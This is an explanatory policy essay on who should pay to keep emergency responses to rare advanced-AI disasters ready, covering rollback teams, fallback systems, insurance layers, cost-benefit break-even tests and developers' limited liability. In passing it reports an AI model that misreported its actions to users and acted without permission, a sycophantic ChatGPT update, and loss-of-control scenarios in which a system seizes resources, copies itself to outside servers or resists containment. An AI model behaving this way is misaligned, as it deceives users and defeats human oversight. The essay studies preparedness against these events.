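# Sharing the cost of standby responses to low-probability risks from advanced AI

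## What a standby response to an AI emergency consists of

A standby response is a capacity to act in a specified AI emergency, kept ready in advance even though it may never be used. It might be a team of engineers who can withdraw a faulty AI model within hours, or a hospital's ability to treat patients without the software it normally relies on. Someone has to pay for that capacity every year, including years without an emergency. Developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), their insurers, outside investors and governments could all contribute, but each has some reason to leave the cost to the others.

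A standby response limits harm once an emergency has started, whereas prevention makes the emergency less likely and compensation gives victims money for harm that has already happened. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra was prevention, since a model that is never released does not need to be recalled. The model sometimes misreported to users what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, liken prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes. Their comparison can be extended to compensation, which is like a fire insurance payout.

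Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for the emergency, watching for warning signs, rescuing people and containing the damage, and rebuilding. A standby response costs money in the first phase and recoups that cost, if ever, in the third. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' published safety policies with this scheme and found that the policies matched the first two phases.

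Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticizes these policies for concentrating on testing models, restricting their use and holding back release, while neglecting the capacity to coordinate a response when those measures fail. This is partly because private companies are "understandably cautious about committing capital to contingent responses". Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against the very worst risks, but argues that extra spending may now do more good on response, because even prevention that works 99% of the time lets some failures through.

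This diagnosis rests on what developers publish, so it would miss a team that a company keeps ready without announcing it. But others who have looked at the field report much the same gap. Gruetzemacher (2026) found extensive work on prevention and very little on what to do after an AI system has escaped human control. The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that few ordinary businesses have updated their crisis plans for AI incidents.

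### Five responses and who would carry them out

**Isolating and rolling back a model.** When a widely used model turns out to be faulty, its developer can cut it off from outside systems and restore an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back a model in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on a Friday. Staff monitored the update over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

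That was a mild fault in a model on servers OpenAI controlled, with a good earlier version available. A harder case is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and to rehearse how staff would escalate an alarm. None of this helps much with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because no developer can recall the copies.

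**Fallback systems.** Hospitals and power grids that depend on a model need a way to carry on without it. The hospital or grid operator has to provide this, since the developer can only fix the model or switch it off. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some American health systems now design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool. The switch probably costs less than making sure clinicians can still do the work unaided, which a hospital also needs. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes safeguards that hospitals are adding to preserve those skills. A grid would similarly need controllers who can balance supply and demand without the model.

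**Surge staff for software flaws.** Attackers using AI can exploit flaws in software faster than its owners can safely repair them. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews quotes Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, on the choice between installing repairs at machine speed, which risks breaking essential systems, and delaying, which leaves them exposed. Extra engineers would ease this dilemma by testing repairs before they are installed.

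The European Union already has a similar arrangement in its Cybersecurity Reserve, which consists of private security firms under contract to help with major incidents. The EU is contributing €36 million, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, hires the firms and assesses national authorities' requests for help. The reserve mainly helps after an attack, so it is only a partial model for a campaign of urgent repairs.

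Responders may need a great deal of computing power at short notice, for instance to test thousands of software repairs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments, universities and companies improvised such a supply. Their consortium grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 research projects, but it overloaded staff and delayed other science planned for the machines. In *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the US National Science and Technology Council concluded from this that the arrangements should be made in advance. A small program office would run the reserve, and the owners of the computers would commit to handing over a large share of them in a crisis. Commenting on the idea, Hewlett Packard Enterprise pointed out that the emergency might itself disable the computers in the reserve. This objection is stronger for an AI emergency, because the same data centres might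 be running the faulty model.

**Government crisis teams** are needed to decide who does what and to use legal powers that companies lack. Under the draft US plan for cyber emergencies that Matthews describes, a coordination group would run the federal response. The FBI would lead the investigation, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would give technical help to the organisations affected. Existing plans are less suited to a loss of control over AI, and Somani and colleagues found that governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to one.

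A crisis team also needs its own experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which senior German, Dutch and French officials responded to criminals using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

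### Readiness, call-out and compensation

Discussions of who should pay for AI emergencies often run three bills together. The readiness cost is what it costs each year to keep the response available, whether or not anyone uses it. The call-out cost is the further cost of carrying the response out when the emergency comes. Compensation is what victims receive for the harm that remains. The first two look different for each kind of response:

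| Standby response | What the readiness cost buys | What the call-out adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model rollback | Engineers on call, a tested earlier version | Overtime, lost sales while the model is offline |
| Hospital or grid fallback | Drills, backup equipment, staff who keep their manual skills | Extra shifts, slower service |
| Surge repair staff | Retainers for outside firms | Fees for additional days worked, interruptions during repairs |
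| Emergency computing | A program office, a shared software platform, spare machines | Running costs, delays to displaced work |
| Government crisis team | Exercises, in-house technical experts | Staff taken from other duties, costs to firms that receive emergency orders |

An invented example shows how much the three bills can differ. Suppose a response has a readiness cost of $200 million a year and a call-out cost of $1 billion, and the chance of needing it is 1% in any year. The disaster would do $100 billion of damage with only an improvised response, and $70 billion with the prepared one. The $30 billion difference is the prepared response's avoided loss, meaning the harm it prevents beyond what an improvised effort would have prevented. Compensating victims in full for the remaining $70 billion would cost far more than either of the other two bills.

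The costs also fall due at different times. The readiness cost is certain and recurs every year. The call-out cost may never fall due, but when it does, someone must find the money within hours or days. Compensation claims can take years to settle. A developer can therefore have one of these costs covered and nothing set aside for the others. For example, liability insurance pays people whom the developer has harmed, but it does not pay to keep engineers on call.

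Keeping the response in the example ready for ten years would cost $2 billion, and the chance that nobody would call on it in that time is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Whether 1% is even roughly right is disputed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks rated below 1 in 100,000 a year, while some forecasts put severe AI risks well above that level, and some researchers rate the danger as high. The cost-sharing problem arises at any probability low enough that the capacity may stand idle for years.

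Standby capacity can do useful work between emergencies. Under the computing proposal, the spare machines would do ordinary research during that time. The National Science and Technology Council estimated the cost at $2 million a year for the program office, another $2 million for the software platform, and 20% of an agency's computing investment for the spare capacity. For an agency that invests $100 million a year, the spare machines would cost five times as much as the other two items together, so their ordinary research could offset much of the total cost. In the EU reserve, services not needed for an incident can likewise go into preparedness work if the contract allows it, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

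### If-then commitments and triggers

A standby response also needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a response or a payment. Developers already use similar conditions in their safety policies. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In its main example, if a model could guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

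Much of the appeal of a standby commitment is that people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, the dangerous capability will arrive. A sceptic who thinks it never will can still accept the commitment, because they expect it to cost little more than the tests. Mengesha and colleagues see a related advantage in settling who acts and how without having to predict when.

The bargain is harder to strike for a standby response. Its "if" is usually an event, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and its "then" is an action that people must be able to take within hours, which leaves no time to hire them after the trigger is met. The sceptic therefore has to pay for readiness from the first year, for an emergency they think will not happen. Ordinary if-then commitments have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic, another leading developer, reported that several of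 its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of getting one set of safeguards ready in time.

Agreed triggers for AI emergencies are mostly missing. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. In the European exercises, this lack delayed the response because officials debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. Badly set triggers also do damage. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and build pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm accumulate. The computing proposal tries to allow for this by having the program office write criteria for activating the reserve and for standing it down. The office could also ask its overseers to activate the reserve in a crisis the criteria don't cover.

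Reporting rules get information about an incident to a government, but someone still has to be ready to act on it. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

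### Insurance terms

Insurance is the most familiar way to share the cost of rare events, and most proposals for AI use its vocabulary. The premium is the price of cover, usually paid yearly. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay the $1 billion call-out cost in the invented example. At a 1% chance a year, its claims would average $10 million a year. The premium would have to be higher than that to cover the insurer's expenses and reward it for the risk of paying out $1 billion in the first year. The premium would buy only a promise of money. The $200 million readiness cost would remain, because it is a certain expense and carries no risk for an insurer to take over.

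The limit is the most an insurer will pay. If the limit is $1 billion and a call-out costs $1.3 billion, the developer pays the remaining $300 million.

Insurers often divide a large risk into layers, each a range of losses that one party agrees to bear. The developer might bear the first $100 million of the call-out cost, one insurer the next $400 million, and a second insurer the next $500 million. If the total were $600 million, the developer would pay $100 million, the first insurer $400 million, and the second $100 million. Insurers of higher layers pay out less often. Insurers can also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. The first insurer might pay a reinsurer to cover half of its claims, so that one disaster does not bankrupt it.

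Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. It is one reason to leave the bottom layer of losses with the developer, who then loses money whenever something goes wrong. Moral hazard can also weaken the standby response itself. A developer whose insurer pays the victims has less to gain from keeping the emergency team at full strength, and the team is easy to cut after several years without an emergency.

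## Deciding which responses to keep ready and what they are worth

Nobody can afford to keep a response ready for every conceivable AI emergency. Governments usually rank emergencies by likelihood and harm, and prepare for the ones at the top. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and prepared for it. Those preparations worked badly against Covid-19 because they did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even the likeliest scenario will probably not take the form planners expect, which makes a capacity built for one scenario a poor investment.

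One proposal is to borrow capability-based planning from defence. Planners list a wide range of emergencies, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to the capabilities that help in many of them. They don't have to judge which emergency is most likely. This method ranks the capabilities but doesn't settle how many to fund. To decide that, planners have to compare costs with benefits, which requires estimating how likely the emergencies are.

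### Choosing capabilities across many scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three either-or questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the decisive step. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario for each.

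This stops planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most at the time. In the 2000s, American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list of capabilities they derived from them leaned heavily towards terrorism. The choice of questions can still bias the list, but outsiders can see the questions.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models". Raters consider every capability in every scenario, using three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

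| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does this scenario create a need for the capability? |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government field it in time without specific preparation? |
| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it? |
| Effectiveness (scale) | How far would it change the course of the crisis? |
| Side effects (scale) | How much harm would its use do to others? |

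The "deployable" gate matters most for a standby response, because a government has little reason to pay in advance for a capability it could put together in time after the emergency starts.

Finally, the government picks a decision rule. Under a "no regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. Under a worst-case insurance rule, it looks only at the most severe scenarios and counts capabilities that are effective and have no substitute. The raters never merge their ratings into a single score, so governments with different attitudes to risk can apply different rules to the same ratings.

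The team piloted the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of them in advance. The shortfall between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) than for cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the outcome decisively. Containing deployed models ranked first under that rule, meeting the standard in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

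These results prove very little. The researchers did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would require assessing 1,820 combinations on several criteria, ideally with several raters for each. Part of the apparent agreement between rules also arises because nearly all of them require a capability to be at least partly effective. The researchers treat the ranking as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

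Two of the suggestions are still useful for designing a standby arrangement. The first is that coordination can come first because it is cheap. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis costs a government almost nothing. The second is that a capability may be worth little without the others. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government that had paid for 11 of them might still be unable to respond.

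### Testing whether a response is worth its cost

Let p be the yearly chance of the emergency, R the readiness cost, C the call-out cost and L the avoided loss. On average, then, the response saves p × L a year and costs R + p × C. It is worth keeping if

p × (L − C) > R.

In the invented example, the average benefit is 1% × ($30 billion − $1 billion), or $290 million a year. This exceeds the $200 million readiness cost by $90 million, so the response passes. The avoided loss includes harm to everyone, most of whom would not be customers or shareholders of the firm that pays.

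People who disagree about p can still use the test by calculating the value of p at which the response breaks even. This is R ÷ (L − C), or $200 million ÷ $29 billion, which is about 0.69% a year, or one emergency every 145 years. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 5% can therefore both support the response. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% would value the response at only $29 million a year, but might support a smaller version that cost less than that.

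If a group has to act on one figure, it can average its members' estimates. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 2%. The average is 1.05%, so the response passes.

The other inputs matter as much as p. The following variations on the invented example keep everything else the same:

| Change to the example | Average yearly benefit | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
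| No change | $290 million | 0.69% |
| An improvised response would hold damage to $75 billion, not $100 billion | $40 million | 5% |
| The prepared response works only 60% of the time | $170 million | 1.18% |
| The emergency would do twice as much damage, and the response would avoid twice as much | $590 million | 0.34% |

The value of preparation depends most on how well improvising would work. If improvising would limit the damage to $75 billion, a prepared response that still limits it to $70 billion avoids only $5 billion more. At a 1% chance, preparation has to avoid at least $21 billion more than improvising would to be worth its cost. With the original avoided loss, the response has to work at least 70% of the time to be worth its cost.

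A capacity that serves several emergencies can be worth its cost even if no single one would justify it. If the chance of the original emergency is only 0.5%, the response is worth $145 million a year, too little to cover its cost. But suppose the same team could also avoid $15 billion of damage in a different emergency, again with a 0.5% chance and a $1 billion call-out cost. This adds $70 million a year, and the total of $215 million is just enough. The sum would be too high if the two emergencies were likely to happen at the same time, because one team could not fully deal with both.

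Where a response depends on several capabilities, the test has to cover the whole set. Suppose the $200 million pays for four capabilities at $50 million each, and the response fails if any one is missing. The first capability avoids nothing when tested alone and so looks worthless, while the fourth, added to the other three, appears to be worth the full $290 million. Neither figure helps much in deciding what to buy, so the comparison should be between the $290 million and the combined cost of all four.

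### Estimates of the danger and of what safety is worth

The broadest recent source for the probability is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 was 10% or more, assuming nobody took further measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming practical safety measures were in place, their average estimate was still above 5% for every risk.

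A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, three times the break-even figure in the example. But any one response would help in only some of the catastrophes on the list. Engineers who can withdraw a faulty model, for example, could do little about mass unemployment. If a response helped in a third of those catastrophes, its chance of being useful would be about 0.7% a year, almost exactly the break-even figure.

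There are also reasons to doubt the 10%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but still startling. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Britain's risk assessment uses a far lower probability, 1 in 100,000 a year, as its cut-off. At that probability, the response in the example would have to avoid about $20 trillion of damage to be worth its cost.

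Some economists have estimated how much society should spend in total on reducing AI risk, rather than valuing individual responses. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models people who divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The risk either materialises after ten years or goes away. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last, and no amount of spending eliminates it. At the best budget, another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar spent on consumption.

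Jones values a life at $10 million, in line with US government practice, which is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. This leads to a rough formula:

share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Even with deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the calculation supports spending 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, of GDP.

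The full model gives much larger budgets. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9% to 29.5%. The highest figure comes from also counting the lives of one future generation. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, again counting only people alive today. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in 33% of runs, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

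These figures concern risk reduction in general, most of which could be prevention, so they cannot show that any particular standby response is a good purchase. They also depend heavily on how effective the spending is. Jones has no measurements of this and tries almost the whole range from useless to highly effective. In the main case, if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best budget would fall to zero. Although it is harder to tell whether a $200 million response would work, the results do suggest that society's total willingness to pay is unlikely to rule it out. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, over a thousand times the cost of the response.

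Other economic work reaches similar conclusions. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. This figure assumes the risk is removed completely, which no real programme would do, so it is best read as an upper limit. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on catastrophes, without appealing to the value of distant generations.

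### A worked valuation from pandemics

Spare vaccine factories are a closer example of a standby response than anything in the models of AI risk. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated the value of a programme to build spare factories and supply chains before the next pandemic. The programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that, and would make it possible to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months.

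The prepared programme was compared with a competent improvised effort, in which governments build as much capacity as they can once the pandemic starts and manufacturers begin production before regulators approve the vaccines. The prepared programme still reaches its target about seven months sooner. After costs, and counting only the next significant pandemic, it is worth $504 billion more in present value, which counts future sums for less than immediate ones.

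Preparation also reduces spending during the pandemic itself by $32 billion, because governments no longer have to buy so much scarce capacity in a rush. The same could happen with AI if, for example, software engineers charged much more during a crisis than under a contract signed beforehand. C in the formula should therefore be the call-out cost of the prepared response minus the cost of an improvised one. The running example doesn't need this subtraction because it counts the cost of improvising as part of the $100 billion of damage.

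The programme passes by a wide margin. In 2023, Glennerster and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1% a year, or one in 105 years. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cites a forecast of three such pandemics a century. The forecasts differ by a factor of three, but the chance would have to be 20 times lower than the 2023 estimate for improvising to be the better choice. Governments could therefore fund the programme without deciding which forecast is right. The invented AI response has much less room for error, because it would not be worth keeping ready if the true chance were 0.6% instead of 1%.

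Neither the size of the gain nor the margin applies to AI. The estimate of how often pandemics of different sizes occur uses records of 476 epidemics since 1600, and no comparable record of AI disasters exists. People also know what a vaccine factory can do, but nobody has had to contain a powerful AI system that was resisting them in a real emergency.

The two calculations also use very different values for a life. Glennerster and colleagues use a worldwide figure of $1.3 million, while Jones uses $10 million for Americans. If the example's $30 billion of avoided loss consisted entirely of deaths, it would represent 3,000 deaths at the higher value and about 23,000 at the lower one. An AI emergency could easily cross borders, so anyone valuing a response needs to state which figure they used.

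### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Calculating the avoided loss for an AI emergency requires estimating the effects of events that have never happened. American insurers already make such estimates for terrorism. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack, including its coordinates, and insurers have to report how much they would pay out. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI disasters. They argue that war games about AI produce plenty of stories but no systematic estimates of losses, which insurers have the statisticians and experience to supply.

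In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The insurers' estimates, published in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), add up to about $14.6 billion. The cyberattack accounts for $12.9 billion of this, and property damage and harm to workers account for the rest. So insurers can already estimate the losses from a long cloud outage, which an AI emergency might cause. The exercise can also cover larger disasters. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

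The exercise is cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Taking part is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the American exercise in 2017.

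But an insurer's estimate gives only part of what the test needs. It covers only insured losses, and the Treasury usually leaves out liability claims because they are hard to predict. Those claims could be a large part of the losses if a developer's own model caused the disaster. Insurers also estimate the damage but not what a better response would save. This would be fairly easy to fix by having them estimate their losses in each scenario with and without a better response. For example, the Ashburn scenario assumes that the cloud provider restores service within 168 hours. If insurers also estimated their losses for a 48-hour outage, the difference would be the insured part of what a faster recovery is worth.

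The insurers also don't estimate how likely the attack is, because the Treasury tells them to assume that it has happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, proposes that insurers estimate likelihood as well. One team would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently would assign each a probability and a range of losses. In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss from each. As the teams repeat the process, they price more disasters that nobody had previously imagined.

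The paper shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That is easy to achieve for kinds of disaster that have never occurred, since an estimate based only on past events would put their cost at zero. No one has tested whether underwriters can judge the probability of an AI disaster, and the terrorism exercise provides no evidence on this because the underwriters in it have never been asked to judge probabilities.

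Critics might also object that AI disasters, unlike a single bombing, could spread around the world and set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this is a serious worry, but reply that much of the damage would be of a familiar kind, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, whose cost insurers can estimate whether or not AI helped to cause it. This is a good answer for disasters in which people misuse AI, but a weaker one for loss of control, where the damage depends on what the system would do next. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in late 2001 and now has a working insurance market, although the government has promised to pay most of the largest losses.

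### When nobody knows the odds

All of these calculations face a more basic objection. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* applies a more pessimistic idea to advanced AI, the "radical uncertainty" of the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in which people cannot even list all the relevant events. If so, multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed loss produces a number that looks precise but means very little. Mengesha and colleagues leave probabilities out of their method for similar reasons.

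This is a good reason not to present the $290 million as a measurement, but it is a weaker objection to the break-even figure. A government that accepts the other inputs and still refuses to pay $200 million a year is acting as though the chance were below 0.69%, even if it never states a number. Stating the threshold at least gives people a specific figure to dispute.

A ranking that leaves out probabilities still involves guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattacks to their list would move cyber capabilities up the ranking. They concede that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights.

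Extreme outcomes are a harder problem because a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dominate the average. Glennerster and colleagues faced this problem even with four centuries of data. They assumed that no future pandemic would be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Without that cap, the programme's net gain rises from $504 billion to about $1.3 trillion. AI has no historical worst case to use as a cap. In the invented example, adding a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that the response prevents a $1 trillion loss would raise its value by $100 million a year, half its readiness cost. Adding extreme cases like this can make almost any response pass the test. A sensible precaution is to run the test with and without them. If a response passes only with them, its funders should know that the result depends on the least certain part of the estimate.

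Emergencies that nobody has imagined create the opposite bias, because a response might help in some of them and the formula leaves out that benefit. The omission matters most for general capacities, such as spare engineers or computing power, and least for narrow ones, such as a tool that can withdraw only one company's model. When the formula gives two responses about the same value, the one that helps in more of the planners' scenarios is probably the better buy, since it is also more likely to help in an emergency they missed.

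## Why a single firm pays for less than the response is worth

The hypothetical response's average benefit of $290 million a year is based on harm to everyone. A developer deciding whether to pay the $200 million readiness cost would calculate the benefit differently, because harm to strangers costs it money only if a court makes it pay or if customers and investors leave.

A firm's refusal to pay for a standby response is sometimes sound business and sometimes calls for a remedy from outside the firm. The test is whether an owner who would bear all of the damage and judged the odds well would pay. If that owner would refuse too, forcing the firm to pay would waste money. If the owner would pay but the firm won't, the refusal is a market failure, in a loose sense that includes errors of judgment, and there is a case for intervening.

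Some firms have a duty to look beyond their own losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors could use this duty to justify spending more on protection than the company would get back. But the duty doesn't specify how much to spend, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

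### When the damage exceeds what the firm can pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects the care people and firms take to avoid accidents. Once the damage exceeds everything a firm owns, further damage costs it nothing, so it has too little reason to prevent the excess.

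Suppose claimants could reach at most $20 billion of a developer's assets. The developer would lose $20 billion whether the disaster did $100 billion of damage or the response held the damage to $70 billion. Its shareholders would therefore have been better off without the yearly $200 million bill for the response.

A smaller disaster gives the developer some reason to pay. Suppose the response cuts a $25 billion loss to $17.5 billion. The developer saves $2.5 billion of the $7.5 billion avoided, or $1.5 billion after the $1 billion call-out cost. For the response to pay for itself, the developer would have to put the chance of this emergency at about 13% a year. For society as a whole, about 3% would be enough.

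The next table returns to the $100 billion disaster and varies the developer's wealth. It assumes that courts would hold the developer liable for all the damage, and it subtracts the call-out cost from the savings.

| Assets claimants can reach | Developer's saving in the emergency | Average yearly saving at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $80 billion | $9 billion | $90 million |
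| $91 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |
| $100 billion or more | $29 billion | $290 million |

So a developer needs about $91 billion within claimants' reach before the response is worth its cost to the developer alone.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews two complications that economists have added. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance.) The first is that safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because in a bankruptcy the money it spent on safety would have gone to claimants anyway. This discount shrinks as the disaster becomes rarer. In the example, it is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year.

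The second is more important. Bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. Suppose the developer with $80 billion in the table has future profits worth $500 billion. The disaster would bankrupt it only if there were no response, so the response would be worth about $5 billion a year to the owners. The developer with $20 billion goes bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing. Fear of bankruptcy can also make a firm spend less on safety. A startup may worry much more about running out of investors' money than about being sued, and would then cut spending on preparing for rare disasters to stay in business. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position.

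Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect. Firms can also arrange their corporate structure to keep assets away from claimants, so one warning sign is a developer that puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. Another is a safety budget that covers only accidents the firm would survive.

### How much developers could pay in 2026

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably couldn't, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to by raising more money.

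Those figures are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price implied a value of $1.5 trillion when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The company itself was selling about 956 million shares at that price (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $79 billion before fees. Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand. It could therefore pay a $20 billion judgment several times over, and on paper it meets the $91 billion threshold. Less is public about OpenAI. Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026.

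But claimants can't collect a company's market value. A developer could raise money by selling new shares, but it would have to do so just after its model had caused a disaster. Trout notes that OpenAI's investors might respond to a huge liability by putting in more money or by rushing to sell. Paying claims from income would be slow. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and at that rate $20 billion would take about two and a half years. The company also has plans for the cash it holds. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy the suppliers of that computing power could compete with victims for its remaining assets.

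Even this much wealth changes little for the largest disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic might now be able to pay for a disaster on Katrina's scale. But a $1 trillion disaster would probably bankrupt the company even if a response cut the damage to $700 billion, so it would have no financial reason to fund the response.

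Even a developer that can pay for the damage may not have to, because victims would need to show that its model caused their losses. Trout expects this to be difficult when many AI systems interact. In the example, the response would be worth $200 million a year to a very rich developer only if it expected courts to charge it for at least 70% of the damage. If it expected to pay for half, the response would save it an average of only $140 million a year.

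Trout concludes that other problems matter more than judgment-proofness. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. This is only a gut feeling. It may be right about how these companies behave in general, but a board deciding on one $200 million team might pay closer attention to what the company stands to lose.

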